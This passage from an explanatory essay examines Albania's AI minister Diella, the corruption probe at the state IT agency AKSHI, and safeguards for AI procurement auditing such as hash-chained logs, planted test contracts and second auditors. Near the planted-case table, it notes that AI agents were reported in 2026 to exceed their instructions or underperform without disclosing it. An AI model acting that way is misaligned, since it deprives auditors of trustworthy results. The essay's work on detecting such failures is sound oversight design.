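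Nobody has proved any of this in court. As of August, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the contracts to develop Diella were not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by a network of investigative journalists. Karçanaj's house arrest lasted only a few weeks, according to Almakos. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* explains that the High Court replaced it with a duty to report to investigators twice a month, and that she may not leave the country. She was still reporting on 17 November 2026, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

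### What Diella does

So far Diella has mostly answered questions on a website and helped people apply for documents, which may prevent some petty bribery because people no longer have to go through a clerk. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption* mentions a German think tank's view that the AI ministry had made decisions on tenders more efficient and impartial. That view is hard to reconcile with Shehu's finding in February 2026 that Diella was technically still a chatbot. The government has also published no tender that Diella decided.

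According to Tirfax News, Rama said in 2025 that an AI procurement system developed with Microsoft would be fully operational by the end of 2026. At the presentation of the new model, which Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) dates to 17 November 2026, he said the government was ready to start building it. The official transcript, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes a system in which Diella would open each bidder's records in more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the review of bids. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn, apparently of 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

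It is unclear how much Diella would decide. Rama told a forum in Paris that month that he was aiming for procurement run entirely with AI (24 Orë, *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*), but the government's account says that people will make the decisions. Rama has also promised that every step of Diella's work will be auditable and traceable (Telegrafi, *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*). By October 2025, however, the government had released nothing about Diella's code, its training data or who supervises it.

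None of this shows that anybody has captured Diella, and there would be little to gain from capturing a chatbot that doesn't judge tenders. The worry is about the planned system. If Diella had been checking tenders in 2025, the people prosecutors now accuse would have been running both it and the databases it relied on.

It might also have missed the alleged scheme. Some of the suspect tenders were state secrets. Prosecutors say firms posed as competitors, so the tenders would have seemed to attract several bidders. In his November speech Rama cited Albania's low share of single-bidder contracts (23%, against 32.3% in the EU) as evidence of healthy competition, but sham bidders would lower that share too. Software might have flagged that many losing firms withdrew their appeals, though it could not have shown why.

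Human prosecutors brought the case. Their office, which opened in 2019, does not answer to the prime minister and has pursued people much closer to him than AKSHI's director. In October 2025 it indicted the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, over the tender for a €190 million tunnel. Rama had no power to close the investigation. When a court suspended Balluku, he challenged the decision, and the Constitutional Court reinstated her until it could rule, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). Protesters who accused the government of obstructing the courts clashed with police in January.

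### Who hires and pays the auditor

AKSHI's place in government matters even if every charge fails, because auditors tend to please whoever hires and pays them. The clearest evidence is the Indian pollution experiment mentioned earlier, from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions, and an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose a client. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

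For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit.

The experiment made all these changes together, so it does not show which one mattered most, and it studied factories rather than ministries. But a ministry that buys its own auditing software is in much the same position as the factories were, since a software company that flags many of the ministry's contracts may not be hired again. A parliament or audit office could buy the software from its own budget, choose which supplier checks which ministry by lot, and have auditors recheck a sample of the contracts that the software cleared.

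### Depending on a private supplier

Few audit offices can build a leading AI model, so most would rent one from a company. Renting would take some control away from local politicians, which may help in a country where they are the main threat, but it would give that control to the company.

The company that supplies the tool can change the model, so a contract that passed last year may be flagged this year, or the reverse. It can raise its prices once the audit office has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. It may also be a large government contractor, in which case its software would be checking the company's own invoices.

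The vendor's home government can also apply pressure. In May 2025 AP reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Whatever happened, an anti-corruption agency investigating a powerful foreign company would have reason to worry about where its own software runs.

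An office can depend less on its supplier by running a downloadable model on its own computers. It then decides when the model changes and can rerun an old case exactly as before. But the model may be weaker, and the office needs engineers, whom audit offices find hard to recruit. In many countries those engineers would work for a state IT agency like AKSHI, so the office would depend on the government it audits instead of the supplier.

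A cheaper precaution is to keep a fixed set of old cases with known outcomes and test every new version of the model on them before using it. If the new version misses cases that the old one caught, the office should find out why before accepting the update.

### Which safeguards would work

Independent ownership of the tool is the most important safeguard, because a government that controls the owner can quietly weaken all the others. Independence depends on who appoints the head of the office that owns the tool, who can dismiss them and who sets the budget. Albania's government passed its programme in September 2025 with 82 votes in a parliament of 140. Under a simple-majority rule, it could have appointed or dismissed a chief auditor alone. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed 94 votes, and so support from other members. But if the parties can't agree under a two-thirds rule,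 the post may stay empty for years, which would suit a corrupt government, so the old head should stay until parliament chooses a new one.

Tamper-evident logs protect the list of flags. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry, and any change to the entry would change its hash. Each new entry also includes the hash of the one before it, so somebody who deletes entry 500 must rewrite every later entry, which changes the final hash. If the office publishes the final hash every evening, anyone who saved it can prove that the log was altered.

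The same method helps an office that does not want officials to study its model. The office can publish a hash of the model and its thresholds in January, then release the files the next year, once it has replaced them. Outsiders can then confirm that the office did not change the model or raise the thresholds during the year.

A log of the tool's flags can't show that the data was complete or that anyone investigated a flag. It is also useless if someone can remove a flag before the software records it.

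Planted test cases can reveal flags that disappear. An outside body slips invented corrupt contracts into the data and counts how many reach the investigators. This works well if somebody is suppressing flags on a large scale, and badly if they are protecting only a few friends:

| Share of flags suppressed | Chance that 30 planted cases reveal it | Planted cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
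| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 598 |

These figures assume that the suppressed flags are a random selection and that the tool would otherwise flag every planted case. The bottom row shows the earlier example, with 30 deleted flags. Testers could detect suppression more reliably by making the planted cases resemble contracts with politically connected firms, whose flags somebody would want to remove. Planted cases also test the software itself. In 2026 AI developers reported that their agents sometimes exceeded their instructions or underperformed without disclosing it. Without planted cases, an audit office could not tell whether a ministry had few flags because it was clean or because the model was underperforming.

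Brazil's audit courts suggest another inexpensive check. If an office assigns flags to reviewers at random, each reviewer should clear about the same share. A reviewer who clears 80% of the flags against the ruling party's officials, when colleagues clear half, should have to explain the difference.

Outsiders can check the tool's labels and thresholds without the office's permission by replicating it on open data. A university could train its own model on published contracts and ask why the official tool never flags a firm that the university's model ranks near the top for risk. Ukraine's volunteers already do something similar. But outsiders can see only what the government publishes, which would not have included the egg contract or AKSHI's secret tenders. For classified spending, the best substitute is a small security-cleared team from a different institution.

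A second auditor helps with all five points, as long as it is separate from the first. If officials have a 20% chance of capturing each auditor and the chances are independent, they have a 4% chance of capturing both. That could rise to nearly 20% if both auditors use the same database or the same prime minister appoints both heads. Albania's prosecutors could investigate AKSHI because they had their own investigators, budget and court. Two auditors also cost more, and honest officials have to answer the same questions twice, which could add to the slowdowns described earlier. The second office could limit both problems by rechecking only a random sample of the first one's decisions.

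### Who audits the auditor?

An office that can read every record is dangerous even if nobody captures it. Its staff could look up a rival's mortgage, sell information to a contractor, or blackmail a mayor with what they found. The Pakistani tax inspectors who took more in bribes once they had more to threaten people with had far less information than such an office would.

The office could search records without seeing names. Software can match payments, company owners and payrolls using codes instead of names, provided that each person has the same code in every database. Wuhan's rule about several bidders with the same owner, for example, would work on codes. Another institution, such as a court, would hold the key and release a name only when a flag justified it. This protects ordinary employees and company owners better than it protects a mayor, because anyone can work out who signed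 a town's contracts. Searches for a named person should require a second signature and be recorded in the log that the office's own staff can't edit.

The auditors' finances need checking as well. Albania's constitution requires its special prosecutors and their close relatives to agree to regular checks of their bank accounts and personal communications. The checks are very intrusive, and few good lawyers would welcome them, but they address the risk that prosecutors themselves take bribes. The staff who run an AI audit tool, including the supplier's engineers, have at least as much opportunity to take bribes.

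Storing all the records in one place also makes them a target for attackers. In July 2022 a cyberattack, which Albania blamed on Iran, forced the government to take e-Albania offline. An intruder in a database built to find corruption would learn which officials had something to hide. If the tool instead queried each ministry's records where they are and stored only the flags, a break-in would expose less. However, the tool would run more slowly, and each ministry would have more chances to interfere.

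Every auditor needs checking, and institutions can check each other. Parliament can appoint an outside firm to examine the audit office's accounts, and another country's audit office can review its methods, as national audit offices already do for each other. Prosecutors can investigate the audit office's staff, and the office can audit the prosecutors' spending. These checks fail if one party controls all the institutions involved. They also fail if nobody can remove an auditor who abuses the post, so a court should be able to dismiss the head of the audit office for misconduct proven in open court.
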